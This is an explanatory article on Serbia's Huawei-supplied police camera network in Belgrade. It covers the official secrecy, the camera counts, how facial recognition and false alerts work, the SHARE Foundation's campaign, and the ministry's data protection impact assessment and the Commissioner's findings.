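# Huawei's Safe City cameras in Belgrade and the SHARE Foundation's campaign against facial recognition

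## What was bought for Belgrade, and what was kept secret

Safe City is a package of cameras, storage, video-analysis software and command centres that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, sells to police forces. Serbia's Ministry of Interior, which runs the country's police, has been building such a system in Belgrade since the late 2010s, under a project it also calls "Safe Society". The SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade digital rights organisation founded in 2012, opposes using the cameras for facial recognition and leads a citizens' initiative against it, Thousands of Cameras (Hiljade kamera).

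The plan became widely known in early 2019, when Interior Minister Nebojša Stefanović and Police Director Vladimir Rebić announced that police would install 1,000 cameras at 800 places in the capital over the next two years, with software to recognise faces and licence plates. Stefanović added that patrol cars and officers on the street would gradually get such cameras too, and that the network would then spread to highways and regional roads. According to the SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade* (2019), Rebić said on state television that facial recognition was in its "final stage" and that police had already chosen the locations after a broad analysis of events in the city, mainly crimes. Stefanović promised cameras on every street and building around Republic Square, the city's central square. Police would know which street and which car a suspect had come from, and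 who had been sitting in the car, he said in remarks that the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL quoted in 2022. He did not name the supplier, but the Belgrade think tank BFPE concluded from earlier agreements that it was Huawei.

### The Countryman case

The usual account of how Serbia turned to Huawei begins on a summer night, when a Mini Countryman hit Luka Jovanović, 21, on Branko's Bridge in central Belgrade, where he had stopped with car trouble. The driver fled, and Jovanović died after two days in a coma. According to RFE/RL, Serbian officials searched for the suspect for a month before they discovered that he had reached mainland China through Turkey and Hong Kong. They sent photos of him to the Chinese police, who arrested him within three days.

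The crash happened in 2014, as RFE/RL reported. Global Voices' *Hundreds Join a Grieving Father's Silent Protest of Slow Hit-and-Run Investigation* (2014) appeared on 14 August that year, when the driver was still at large and the victim's father had been standing at the bridge every afternoon since 3 August. Huawei dated the crash to 2015 in a case study on its website, and Emerging Europe's *Privacy advocates sound alarm as thousands of Chinese facial recognition cameras*, citing the company, gave the same year for the suspect's flight. Huawei also inaccurately described the victim as a child.

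It is unclear how much the case proves about cameras. Police gave the media footage from Belgrade's old cameras in which the car was recognisably a Mini, a rare model in the city, but the footage did not identify the driver. Police officials complained that some cameras were useless and out of date. Damir Okanović, a road safety campaigner, replied that eight million euros had gone into a fund for video surveillance over five years and that, by his data, not one camera had been bought. The Serbian police already knew whom they wanted when the photos went to China, so the search there was for a man whose face was known. Huawei credited "new technologies" in a city that it did not name, and RFE/RL mentions facial recognition as part of China's surveillance equipment, but neither describes the search that found him.

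The arrest also cannot have started the relationship. The ministry told the SHARE Foundation that it had begun talks with Huawei in 2011, under an infrastructure agreement that the Serbian and Chinese governments had signed in Beijing in 2009. A memorandum of understanding on "Safe Society" followed in 2014. In February 2017 the two sides signed a strategic partnership agreement to introduce "safe city" solutions and eLTE, Huawei's closed 4G radio network for emergency services, which carries video and data between cameras, officers' handsets and command centres. The arrest may have made officials more eager, and it certainly gave the project a story that people remembered.

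### How facial recognition works

A camera films the street and sends the video by cable or radio to a data centre, which stores it. In Belgrade, all the footage goes to the ministry's Command and Operations Centre, according to SHARE staff writing in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*. Detection software then searches the frames for faces and extracts them, but does not identify them at this stage.

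A second program, a neural network trained on very large numbers of photographs, converts each cut-out into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Training pushes two pictures of the same person towards similar lists and pictures of different people towards dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the software treats their templates as vectors *a* and *b* and computes a score, often the cosine of the angle between them:

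s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer *s* is to 1, the more alike the faces are. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a possible match. An officer should then look at both pictures and decide whether they show the same person.

That last step can produce mostly false alerts even when the software rarely flags an innocent person. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day, ten of whom are on a wanted list, and the software picks out nine of the ten but wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in a thousand. It will produce about 109 alerts, of which 100, or more than nine in ten, are false. These numbers are invented, but there is evidence of the same pattern in real systems. SHARE Foundation's *Living under the watchful eye* cites research by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that 95% of the matches from British police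 systems had pointed to the wrong person. That figure is a share of alerts, not of all the faces scanned. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the software to miss more of the people on the list.

Police can compare faces live or retrospectively. In a live search, the software makes a template of every passer-by's face as the camera films and immediately checks it against a list the police drew up beforehand. In a retrospective search, an officer uses stored footage. The officer can compare an unknown face with a database of named people, or search for a known person's face across many cameras to trace where that person was and when. Stefanović's promise about Republic Square, with its street, car and passengers, describes a retrospective search.

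Live search needs a list of people to look for and fast computers, while retrospective search needs an archive of footage. The police can search only as far back as they keep recordings, but they could buy the software later and run it on footage they already have. The reference database determines how many people can be identified, from a few hundred with a list of fugitives to nearly everyone with a national register. Emerging Europe reported in 2020 that the Serbian police planned to use their biometric ID database, which holds photos of almost all citizens aged 16 and over.

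Describing a camera as having "facial recognition" can mislead, because in many systems the camera only supplies a sharp enough picture, while software on a server creates the face template and does the comparison. The same camera can also be used to read number plates or simply to record. Guidelines on video devices by the EDPB, the EU's board of data protection authorities, place smart video analysis on a range from complex biometric techniques to simple counting. Placing Belgrade's system on that range would require knowing which software the ministry has and has switched on. In 2020 the ministry said it neither had nor used any facial recognition software.

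### What Huawei published

The fullest early description of the equipment was Huawei's own case study, which the SHARE Foundation summarised in *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019). Huawei began with nine test cameras at five locations, including the ministry's headquarters, a sports arena, a commercial centre and a police station. It used them to test video retrieval and compression, licence plate recognition, behaviour analysis, facial recognition and a check of picture quality, and reported that all the tests succeeded. The first phase after the 2017 agreement consisted of 100 high-definition cameras at more than 60 key sites and a rebuilt command and data centre in Belgrade.

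Huawei wrote in its case study that this first phase had been in place for more than five months, and RFE/RL dates the case study to five months before Stefanović spoke about the cameras. If both are right, about 100 cameras were running by the spring of 2018, about ten months before the minister presented the system as a plan. Residents seem not to have noticed them at the time. SHARE's director, Danilo Krivokapić, said in SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights* that people first spotted a biometric camera in Belgrade in June 2019.

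Huawei claimed less in its case study than later retellings suggest. It listed facial recognition among the functions it tested on the nine cameras. For the 100 cameras of the first phase, it listed number plates, loitering, abandoned objects, people crossing a virtual line and behaviour analysis "and others", but did not mention faces. The case study is therefore good evidence that Huawei demonstrated facial recognition to the Serbian police, but weak evidence that it delivered it. SHARE also understood the case study to mean that the police could keep the data for up to a year on OceanStor, Huawei's storage system. Huawei gave that period for the results of the video analysis, such as a record of plates and events, and gave no period for the raw footage.

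Huawei also set out where the project was heading. It would cover all of Belgrade first and eventually the whole country.

### The information requests

Before turning to Huawei's website, SHARE sent the ministry two freedom of information requests, one on 1 February 2019 about Stefanović's statement and one on 12 February about Rebić's television appearance. SHARE asked where the cameras would be installed, what analysis had determined the locations, how the ministry had bought the equipment, and whether the ministry had carried out an impact assessment. Serbia's new data protection law requires this study of risks before high-risk processing of personal data.

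The ministry replied on 7 March. It refused to release any procurement documents, saying they were all "confidential". It also said that no document or other medium contained the locations or the analysis behind them. Serbian law gives a right of access only to information that an authority holds in recorded form, so by its account the ministry had nothing to hand over. On the impact assessment, the ministry correctly said that the new law did not yet apply. The law took effect on 21 August 2019, long after the first cameras went up.

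The ministry's answer about the locations is the hardest to reconcile with officials' public statements. Rebić had said on television that the police chose the locations after a broad analysis. Either nobody had written that analysis down, which would be strange for a decision about 800 sites, or the ministry's reply was wrong. SHARE took the reply to mean that the analysis did not exist. A year later, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Analiza procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka* (2020) found that the ministry's documents still contradicted its officials' statements to the media.

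SHARE published the refusals on 22 March 2019 and its article on the case study a week later. Huawei then took the case study down, and by 9:29 a.m. on 30 March SHARE had added a note that the page was gone. SHARE had saved a copy, so the contents survive. Andrej Petrovski, SHARE's director of technology, later told RFE/RL that the removal showed how politically sensitive the matter was for the government. Given the timing, the removal was very likely linked to SHARE's article, but it is unclear whether the ministry asked for it or Huawei acted alone. The episode weakened the argument for confidentiality, since Huawei had advertised for months, in English, much of what the ministry refused to tell citizens. When the Associated Press asked about the system that October, Huawei answered in general terms that it complied with all applicable laws in Serbia (ANSA, 2019).

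The ministry later became somewhat more open. By March 2021, its website listed 243 camera locations, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung study.

### How many cameras

Published totals for the system run from a few hundred to more than 8,000, and most of the spread comes from counting different things. The 1,000 of the 2019 announcement referred to cameras at fixed points in Belgrade. The larger figure comes from a document that the ministry sent in April 2020 to the Commissioner, Serbia's independent authority for data protection and access to information. In it the ministry stated that the police would have 8,100 cameras of all types. ZDNet's *Facial recognition camera projects raise concerns in Eastern Europe* (2021) gives the breakdown:

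| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Cameras on poles | 2,500 |
| Mobile cameras (eLTE terminals) | 3,500 |
| Cameras in police vehicles | 600 |
| Body cameras on uniforms | 1,500 |
| Total | 8,100 |

Fewer than a third of the devices are ordinary street cameras. Stefanović had mentioned patrol cars and officers in 2019, but his figure of 1,000 did not include them. The 2,500 fixed cameras are still two and a half times the number he announced. The extra 1,500 could belong to the highways and regional roads he also mentioned, or to a denser network in the city; the breakdown by type does not show which. RFE/RL's "8,000 surveillance cameras" appears to be the same total, rounded.

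These figures also describe the cameras the police were to have, not those they had installed. In 2020 the ministry's official number of installed cameras was 346, Emerging Europe reported, but volunteers for Thousands of Cameras had already mapped 689. Krivokapić later told SEE Check, citing information from the police, that there were more than 1,000 cameras at 600 locations. If that is right, the ministry reached its announced number of cameras but installed them in fewer places than it had planned.

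A newer official total is hard to find. Ivica Dačić, a later interior minister, visited Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and praised the work done by then, including video-based traffic monitoring and the expansion of the eLTE network. The Serbian government's notice of the visit, *Huawei's new technologies to improve police work*, doesn't give the number of cameras.

### The price and the contract

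The amount Serbia paid is not publicly known. In 2022 RFE/RL reported that few details had emerged about the cost to taxpayers. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy pointed out that the money comes from the state budget. The ministry told SHARE in 2019 that it had taken on the costs and the procurement under a capital project titled "Video surveillance in traffic – phase II". A search of the budget for facial recognition or Huawei would not have found it.

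The date of purchase is uncertain. Emerging Europe calls the 2017 agreement the final contract, while the Centre for Asian Affairs (2021), a research centre at the University of Łódź in Poland, says the ministry bought the technology in 2019 under an undisclosed contract for more than 1,000 cameras. Both can be true if the 2017 agreement set up the partnership and separate orders followed. Only the documents could confirm this, and the ministry has told journalists and campaigners that these are confidential for national security reasons.

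In March 2024 the ministry covertly bought equipment and software to extend the eLTE network, according to classified documents that RFE/RL obtained and N1 summarised in *Documents show Belgrade setting up Huawei-based surveillance system*. The order included mapping software that lets dispatchers call up footage from cameras at a particular spot. Another summary, *Serbia is secretly expanding Chinese surveillance system despite EU warnings*, puts the added capacity at 3,500 cameras. The 2020 breakdown lists the same number of mobile terminals, so the added capacity may be for devices that the police had planned for years. It may equally be for 3,500 new devices, which would bring the total to 11,600.

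## The case for the cameras and the campaign against them

### The ministry's case

The interior ministry has argued that the cameras deter crime and help police find people. In September 2017, Nebojša Stefanović said that video surveillance greatly reduces crime, from pickpocketing to serious offences. Police Director Vladimir Rebić said on television in February 2019 that cameras "work wonders". That April, Stefanović called them a message to drug dealers. In July, when he raised the number planned for Belgrade from 1,000 to 2,000, he spoke of traffic control and organised crime. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy collected these statements in an analysis it wrote with SHARE in November 2019.

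Facial recognition, unlike ordinary street filming, is mainly for finding people. The ministry has said that it needs the technology to track criminals and terrorists, RFE/RL reported. Serbia's 2018 law on police records allows officers to use facial data to identify and find offenders and missing people. The same search could also identify a witness to a crime. Software can search footage much faster than people can. A hundred cameras record 2,400 hours of footage a day, which no team of officers can watch quickly. Rebić discussed the technology with Milan Marinović, the data protection Commissioner. According to the ministry's account, summarised in Identity Week's *Serbian police deny using face recognition*, they thought it could help identify the perpetrators of the most serious crimes, and noted that some of the most developed democracies already use it.

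The ministry offered little evidence for any of this. In its 2019 impact assessment it wrote, without naming a source, that British criminologists think video surveillance can contribute significantly to preventing crime. Fifteen pages later it wrote that the few studies in the field disagree and cannot be compared. According to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, the ministry cited no source or figure showing that Serbia needed such a system against terrorism or robbery. Huawei's case study describes tests and an arrest abroad, but those are not evidence of crimes solved in Belgrade.

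The Centre reviewed the research on cameras and crime. Welsh and Farrington compared 22 sites in 2002 and found that cameras reduced thefts of and from cars but had no effect on violence. When they repeated the work in 2009 with 44 sites, they found that crime had fallen by more than half in car parks but had not changed significantly in city centres or on public transport. Alexandrie's 2017 review found instead that crime fell by about a quarter on streets and in metro stations, but not significantly in car parks. Piza and colleagues reviewed 76 evaluations in 2019 and found reductions in property and drug crime but no significant reduction in violence. The Centre concluded that Rebić's claim of "wonders" was untrue and that Stefanović was partly right.

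These studies cover video surveillance in general, so they don't show whether facial recognition would help police solve more cases. They suggest that Serbia could get most of the deterrent effect without identifying anyone's face. Traffic control requires reading number plates rather than faces. The ministry had already planned to use software in the first phase in Belgrade that searches footage by time, place, direction of movement, and the type and colour of an object. That is often enough to follow a car or a man in a red jacket.

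### SHARE's objections

A live search checks everyone who passes, even if police delete the templates that match nobody. In *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia*, its comments on a later draft law, the SHARE Foundation objected that citizens would be "constantly treated as potential criminals". SHARE's Andrej Petrovski told Gomez, in *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?*, that Belgrade is quite a safe city and that he saw no reasonable grounds for such an intrusive system there.

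SHARE's second concern is the cameras' effect on protest. When they began to appear in 2019, some people reconsidered joining anti-government demonstrations, according to an Associated Press report that ANSA carried that October. At one rally, protesters climbed a pole and taped over a lens. President Aleksandar Vučić had boasted that police could count "each head" at opposition gatherings, and his opponents accused the police of leaking protest footage, with participants' names, to friendly media. The police denied any abuse.

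The ministry listed people counting among the functions for the first phase, which can be done without identifying anyone. But demonstrators can't tell from the street which software is running. Ana Toskić Cvetinović, director of the civil society group Partners Serbia, wrote in 2023 that people who know they are under constant surveillance feel less free to meet or take part in politics. The size of this effect in Belgrade is unknown, because she referred to research without giving figures and the Associated Press report is anecdotal. Secrecy probably increases the effect, because people who don't know what the cameras do may assume the worst.

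SHARE does not trust the police to follow the rules, either. Petrovski told RFE/RL that Serbia has a history of abuse of power and "an absence of accountability for those abuses". In 2011 someone leaked police camera footage of a couple having sex on a car near the Belgrade Arena. The ministry responded that May with a binding instruction that required officers to open the system with personal smart cards and a server to log everything they did. Such controls could in principle catch a leaker, but SHARE doubts that anyone would then be punished. A later leak from Belgrade airport, described below, gives that doubt some support.

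The last objection is that the state, in Petrovski's words, "first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it." The ministry has answered that it uses the cameras only for ordinary video surveillance, which the law allows. That answers the charge of illegal use but not the charge that the purchase prejudged the decision. Once a state has paid for thousands of cameras, officials have a reason to want a law that lets them use every function, and parliament debates that law with the cameras already installed.

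### How often would a live search be wrong?

SHARE also argues that the software would pick out innocent people. How often depends on three numbers: how many people pass, how many of them are on the list, and where the police set the match threshold. If *n* people pass, *w* of them are wanted, the software catches a share *h* of the wanted and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of alerts that are correct is:

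w·h / (w·h + (n − w)·f)

The table uses the earlier example's invented crowd of 100,000 passers-by, ten of them wanted, and varies the threshold. All the rates are assumptions.

| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Wanted people found | False alerts | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 in 100 | 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% |
| Strict | 1 in 10,000 | 7 of 10 | 10 | 41% |
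| Very strict | 1 in 100,000 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 83% |

The police can therefore have few false alerts if they accept missing half the people they want. A longer list also produces more false alerts. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. With 1,000 people on the list, it compares each passer-by with 1,000 faces, so each has about a one in 1,000 chance of a false alert. With 10,000 on the list, the chance is about one in 100.

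British police have had very different results with facial recognition. *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (CNews, 2026) reports that Britain's transport police spent more than £320,000 on a trial that scanned half a million faces and produced a single alert, which was false. One false alert in 500,000 scans is a very low rate, but the trial failed because it found nobody. *Prolaznici pod budnim okom kamera* (Ilić, 2026) reports that London's police credited live facial recognition with 2,500 arrests. That figure leaves out how many people officers stopped by mistake, but it does show that the technology can find wanted people. SHARE cites an older British figure, that 95% of matches were wrong, which does not apply to every use of the technology.

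In a retrospective search, the number of comparisons depends on the size of the database, not the size of the crowd. Suppose an officer takes one face from a recording and compares it with five million ID photos, again with one false match per million pairs. The search will return about five wrong people, plus the right one if the picture is good enough. Searching a list of 5,000 known offenders would return a wrong person only about once in 200 searches, but it could not identify anyone who isn't on the list. After a false live alert, an officer can check the person's documents on the spot, but someone wrongly identified from a recording may not find out until a fine arrives.

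The error argument is strong against a system that uses a loose match threshold or searches the whole ID register, and fairly weak against one that uses a strict threshold and searches a short list. SHARE's other objections don't depend on errors, since more accurate software would make it easier to follow a protester across the city.

### The map and the petition

In an account for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Đorđe Krivokapić, who teaches technology law at the University of Belgrade, traced the Thousands of Cameras initiative to the refused information requests and the discovery of Huawei's case study. Its website went live in mid-May 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, when residents were noticing new cameras. The initiative asked people to photograph the cameras in their neighbourhoods and upload the pictures with coordinates, then checked the entries and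 put them on a public map.

Within two months, volunteers had found twice as many cameras as the police list contained, with large gaps in New Belgrade, Zvezdara and Stari Grad, according to EDRi's *SHARE Foundation presents #hiljadekamera* (2020). SHARE is a member of EDRi (European Digital Rights), a Brussels-based network. By the initiative's petition that November, the count was 1,001 cameras at 469 locations. It reached 1,055 at 473 locations on 20 March 2021, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung study. In 2022 Petrovski put the total across Serbia at about 2,000, most of them in Belgrade.

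The map is good evidence that the official list was incomplete. Volunteers could not tell from the pavement what software the cameras ran, so the map does not show whether they used facial recognition, although campaigners often called the entries "facial recognition cameras".

SHARE also made a ten-minute documentary, released in July 2020 with English subtitles. Serbia's data protection authority took part, which gave the campaign some official weight. Global Voices' *Documentary exposes the threat of facial recognition surveillance in Serbia* quotes Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, who argued in the film that surveillance pushes people to conform and so threatens their sense of who they are.

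The petition, "Don't film my face", called on the government and parliament to immediately ban biometric surveillance in public spaces. It also demanded that the ministry disclose what it had bought, what it had paid and how it used the system, according to BIZLife's *More than 1,000 cameras in Belgrade, petition against biometric surveillance launched*. More than 16,800 people had signed by the spring of 2021, and a crowdfunding appeal raised over a million dinars, about €9,000. The petition was the Serbian part of Reclaim Your Face, EDRi's campaign for a ban across Europe. In January 2021 the European Commission registered the campaign's proposal as a European Citizens' Initiative, which requires a million signatures.

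The campaign drew a lot of attention for one run by a small organisation. In response, the government twice withdrew bills that would have legalised biometric surveillance, and the ministry invited SHARE and the Commissioner to informal consultations. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Ana Martinović from the SHARE foundation*, Martinović, SHARE's lawyer, credited the success to persistence, crowdsourcing and access to politicians in Brussels, which EDRi provided. Those politicians already knew the subject, she said, because the EU was negotiating its AI Act when the Serbian bills came up. But the ministry kept installing cameras throughout the campaign.

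### Have the police used facial recognition?

In 2019 Stefanović seemed to describe a system that was about to start operating. Officials have since denied that it did, but their denials have differed. Rebić called the allegation "absolutely untrue". Slobodan Nedeljković, an assistant interior minister, told a parliamentary hearing on 10 May 2021 that the facial recognition system was not in use at the moment, partly because the Commissioner had found no legal basis for it. In 2023 Toskić Cvetinović said the government's position was that it had installed cameras but had never acquired the software.

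SHARE's staff warned in 2021 that facial recognition could be turned on with a switch, and RFE/RL wrote in 2022 that the feature "has not been activated". Marinović, however, told RFE/RL in another report that, as he understood it, the police did not yet have suitable software. If so, they would have to buy it before they could use facial recognition.

At the protests against lithium mining on 27 November and 4 December 2021, men in plain clothes filmed the crowds with Huawei handsets. People who said that no officer had checked their documents later received fines by post. The Commissioner's staff visited the ministry and the Belgrade police on 13 January 2022. By then police had issued 129 penalty notices in Belgrade and 1,653 elsewhere for the two days. Marinović reported in his notice of the inspection, *The Commissioner conducts supervision procedure in Ministry of Interior* (2022),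 that he had not established any use of facial recognition. The handsets were Huawei EP821 radios with built-in cameras, which the ministry said could not process biometric data.

This finding does not rule out facial recognition, because it relied on the ministry's word about the handsets and on a random sample of files in Belgrade. Charles Rollet of the video surveillance publication IPVM also pointed out to RFE/RL that footage from a radio can be run through facial recognition on a server later. For the fines outside Belgrade, the Commissioner concluded from notices published online that officers had identified people by direct observation, but RFE/RL saw dozens of posted fines that cited video footage.

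RFE/RL's reporters found no facial recognition either, but they learned how police had made some of the identifications. Police played footage on a screen in a station and told officers to point out anyone they knew. Others searched social media profiles for matching faces. Some officers testified that they had quotas of people to identify. Tara Petrović of Civic Initiatives, a legal group that analysed 254 of the cases, called it "a system of low-tech facial recognition". Judges threw out several cases because police could not prove that they had told people about the filming. The episode supports SHARE's fear about protest, though it also shows that police can identify people without special software, which could let them do the same for a crowd of any size.

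In 2021 the ministry tried to buy Griffeye Analyze DI Pro, a Swedish forensic program that can compare faces and that Europol also uses, and wanted to deploy it at once, according to Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan*. By April 2022 it had not completed a purchase. Marinović thought that using the program would be illegal and expected the ministry to keep trying. The program is designed for a single investigator working through images, not for a network of street cameras, so it would have suited retrospective search. Later accounts conflict on whether the ministry got it. Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit* refers to an attempt, while a 2026 report by BIRN, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, refers to a purchase.

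The Geopost's translated *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents*, the same 2026 report, contains the most direct challenge to the denials. It says an anonymous source in the ministry told BIRN that the ministry had bought and installed two other facial recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC and FindFace from Russia's NtechLab. FindFace can send live alerts and search recorded video. The ministry did not comment. One sentence in the translation says the ministry itself confirmed that both programs are operational, but this is probably a mistranslation of "the source".

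Other evidence gives some support to the single unnamed source, whose account would be weak on its own. The ministry's procurement plan for 2019 included an "NEC facial recognition system", for which it never published a tender. In the same year the technology non-profit Qurium found a FindFace server in Serbia, and in 2020 NtechLab's co-founder told Forbes that the company had clients there, though these may not have included the police. The procurement plan is still hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement in 2020 that it neither had nor used such software, unless the purchase fell through or came later. On this evidence, the police probably have facial recognition software now, but it is much less clear whom they have searched for with it or whether they have connected it to the Huawei cameras.

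In November 2024 a canopy collapsed at Novi Sad railway station, killing 16 people and setting off mass protests across the country. Within days the tabloid Informer published surveillance camera pictures of Nikola Ristić, a 29-year-old activist, walking through Belgrade airport, and insinuated that he had gone abroad for instructions. The Commissioner inspected the interior ministry and the airport company. According to NUNS's *Where did Informer get the images from surveillance cameras*, he found that an unlimited number of employees of the ministry, the border police, the customs administration and the intelligence agency BIA could access the airport's footage, and that no agreements governed their access.

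Because so many people had access, he could not establish who had leaked the pictures. He closed his inspection of the ministry without imposing any measures and did not inspect the BIA or customs. In May 2025 he warned the airport and ordered it to sign agreements with the agencies. Almost a year later, the airport had reported signing only one, with the BIA, though it told BIRN that it had signed them all. A Belgrade court ordered Informer to pay Ristić damages, and the tabloid appealed.

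The leak involved ordinary footage, and the inspection found no sign of face matching. Someone who knew when Ristić was flying could have found him by eye. Much of the other documented surveillance of the protest movement has targeted phones. Amnesty International (2026) reported unlawful use of spyware and digital forensic tools, and SHARE confirmed that at least 14 people, including student activists and a member of parliament, had been targeted with advanced spyware since the start of 2026. Neither BIRN's report on the two programs nor the airport inspection names a protester whom police identified by a face match.

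Facial recognition has also spread to public bodies outside the police. Novi Sad's bus company put cameras in 200 buses and linked them to central software that can recognise faces and store up to a million profiles, according to Vreme's *BIRN pazi mreza masovnog nadzora snimaju te biometrijske kamere*. Schools and hospitals have bought surveillance equipment too. In 2022 the Commissioner ordered a Belgrade health centre to stop processing biometric data and delete its database. In recent years, however, he has mostly checked institutions in writing and accepted statements that the equipment was not in use, according to Partneri Srbija's *Digitalni nadzor u javnim ustanovama* (2026). A written check would not uncover NeoFace Watch or FindFace at the interior ministry if officials there chose not to mention them.

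## The police impact assessment and the Commissioner's findings

### What the law requires

The data protection law requires the police to assess the risks of a system like Belgrade's before they start using it. Facial recognition on city streets involves two of the cases in which Article 54 makes an impact assessment compulsory: large-scale use of sensitive data, such as biometric data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public areas.

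In an assessment, most organisations must describe the processing and its purpose, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out safeguards. Article 54 exempts the police from showing necessity and proportionality in the assessment when they process data to fight crime or protect public security. But under Article 13, police processing is still lawful only if it is necessary for their work and another law provides for it. That law must specify at least the objectives, the personal data and the purposes.

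The legal scholar Milana Pisarić (2026) explains in *Personal Data Processing by the Police in Serbia* that the exemption does not apply when the police process data for other purposes, which fall under the general rules. The ministry bought the Belgrade cameras under a project called "Video surveillance in traffic", so it arguably needs the full four-part assessment for ordinary traffic management.

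Under Article 55, the police must ask the Commissioner for an opinion before they begin processing that will create a new collection of data, if the assessment shows a high risk without safeguards or if the technology itself poses one. The Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection's *Odluka o listi vrsta radnji* (2019), a decision of 19 June, sets a simpler rule that whoever makes an assessment must then request his opinion before starting the processing. He has 60 days to answer and can take another 45 in complex cases, not counting time spent waiting for information. Article 54 also calls for a review whenever the level of risk changes. Adding face matching to cameras that already film the street would be such a change.

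### The ministry's 2019 assessment

The ministry completed its assessment in September 2019, within weeks of the law taking effect, and sent it to the Commissioner on 23 September. SHARE, Partners Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy obtained it from him through an information request and published a joint analysis in November. They praised the ministry for acting quickly. The assessment gave the public the first official details of the system.

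The ministry described a project in two phases. In the first, it had installed 59 movable and 47 fixed cameras at 61 locations, with functions much like those in Huawei's case study. The software could also condense long recordings into short summaries. The three organisations' example was a clip showing only people who had worn a particular symbol in one municipality over the past week. In the second phase, the ministry planned to add cameras at more than 800 new locations within three years, along with automatic face recognition and software to trace vehicles' routes on a map. It would also equip police stations across the city's municipalities to view the footage.

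The ministry therefore told the Commissioner in writing that it intended to use facial recognition. This is consistent with its 2020 statement that it neither had nor used such software, because the assessment described facial recognition as a future function.

The most detailed part of the assessment dealt with security. Footage and analysis results were stored in a guarded data centre, on an isolated police network with no internet connection. The system logged what technical staff did, and an alarm would go off if anyone tried to gain access without following the procedure. Huawei was developing encryption to prevent changes to the analysis results. The ministry was also drafting rules with five levels of access, from watching live video to defining searches and copying the results. The assessment named three police stations where officers watched live footage, but did not describe any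 protection there.

The ministry wrote that police filming in public does not violate anyone's rights because it is a legitimate police activity. The only risk it named was the "human factor". This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Article 54, which requires an assessment for large-scale monitoring of public areas even when the police have a good reason for the monitoring.

| Required of the police by Article 54 | What the ministry provided | The three organisations' verdict |
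|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive description of the processing | Phases, camera numbers and technical functions | Missing for facial recognition |
| Assessment of risks to people's rights | The "human factor" | Not done |
| Measures against those risks | None tied to a specific right | Not described |
| Technical, organisational and staffing measures | Isolated network, logs, access levels | Partly described |

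The ministry did not explain when officers would search for faces, whose biometric data they would compare them with, or whether a person would check the results. It did not give separate storage periods for the footage and the analysis, or make clear whether it was assessing the cameras already running or those still to come. The organisations concluded that it had not assessed facial recognition at all. They were right on this point, because a live search for ten fugitives and a search of the entire ID register carry very different risks, and the Commissioner could not have told from the assessment which the police had in mind.

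The organisations also accused the ministry of using research and foreign examples selectively. Besides its contradictory claims about cameras and crime, the ministry had cited countries that rely heavily on video surveillance and ignored places that restrict it. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had banned their local authorities from using facial recognition that year. The organisations did acknowledge a September 2019 ruling in which the High Court of England and Wales accepted police use of the technology, after finding that officers had announced it in advance and used it for a limited time and specific purposes. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in August 2020, partly because the police force's impact assessment was deficient.

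Their last main criticism was that the ministry had not shown that the system was necessary or proportionate. The ministry gave no Serbian crime figures and did not consider whether ordinary cameras, or fewer of them at places with a known crime problem, would be enough. SHARE acknowledged in 2022 that the police were not strictly required to answer these questions in the assessment. But Article 13 required the police to answer them somewhere.

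The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy and its partners also pointed out that Serbia's law, unlike the EU directive on police data, includes a general principle of transparency that applies to the police too. They considered the ministry's secrecy about locations and plans a serious breach of this principle.

### The Commissioner's opinion

The Commissioner had published his opinion by 18 November 2019, within the 60-day limit. He found that the ministry had not carried out the assessment in line with the data protection law, according to the SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* (2019). SHARE wrote that he had confirmed the three organisations' findings. He shared their overall conclusion, but SHARE did not report his reasons, so the criticisms about selective research and necessity can be attributed only to the organisations.

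The opinion did not oblige the ministry to stop. Article 79, as set out in the Republic of Serbia's *Draft Law on Personal Data Protection*, treats such an opinion as a warning that planned processing is likely to break the law. The same article gives the Commissioner stronger powers to order an authority to bring its processing into line by a deadline and to ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Article 55 lets him use these powers alongside an opinion. He can also start misdemeanour proceedings, but the fines for breaching the law's principles range only from 50,000 to 2,000,000 dinars (roughly €430 to €17,000), which is unlikely to deter a ministry buying thousands of cameras.

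SHARE did not mention any order or ban, and itself called on the ministry to suspend the system. In 2019 the ministry described facial recognition as a plan, so banning it then would have changed little. Banning the cameras would have been harder to justify, since Serbian law allows the police to film public places.

The ministry kept installing cameras, but in 2021 it cited his view in parliament as one reason for not using facial recognition, so the warning seems to have influenced its public position. If BIRN's source is right about NeoFace Watch and FindFace, however, the warning did not stop the ministry from buying facial recognition software.

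### The 2022 drafts

The ministry began consulting its critics in September 2021, after the government withdrew a bill that would have legalised biometric surveillance. The SHARE Foundation's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2022) lists seven meetings between then and November 2022. At the fifth, on 13 May 2022, a ministry working group presented the first draft of a new impact assessment. SHARE sent comments on 3 June, the ministry circulated a revised draft on 21 November, and SHARE commented again on 8 December.

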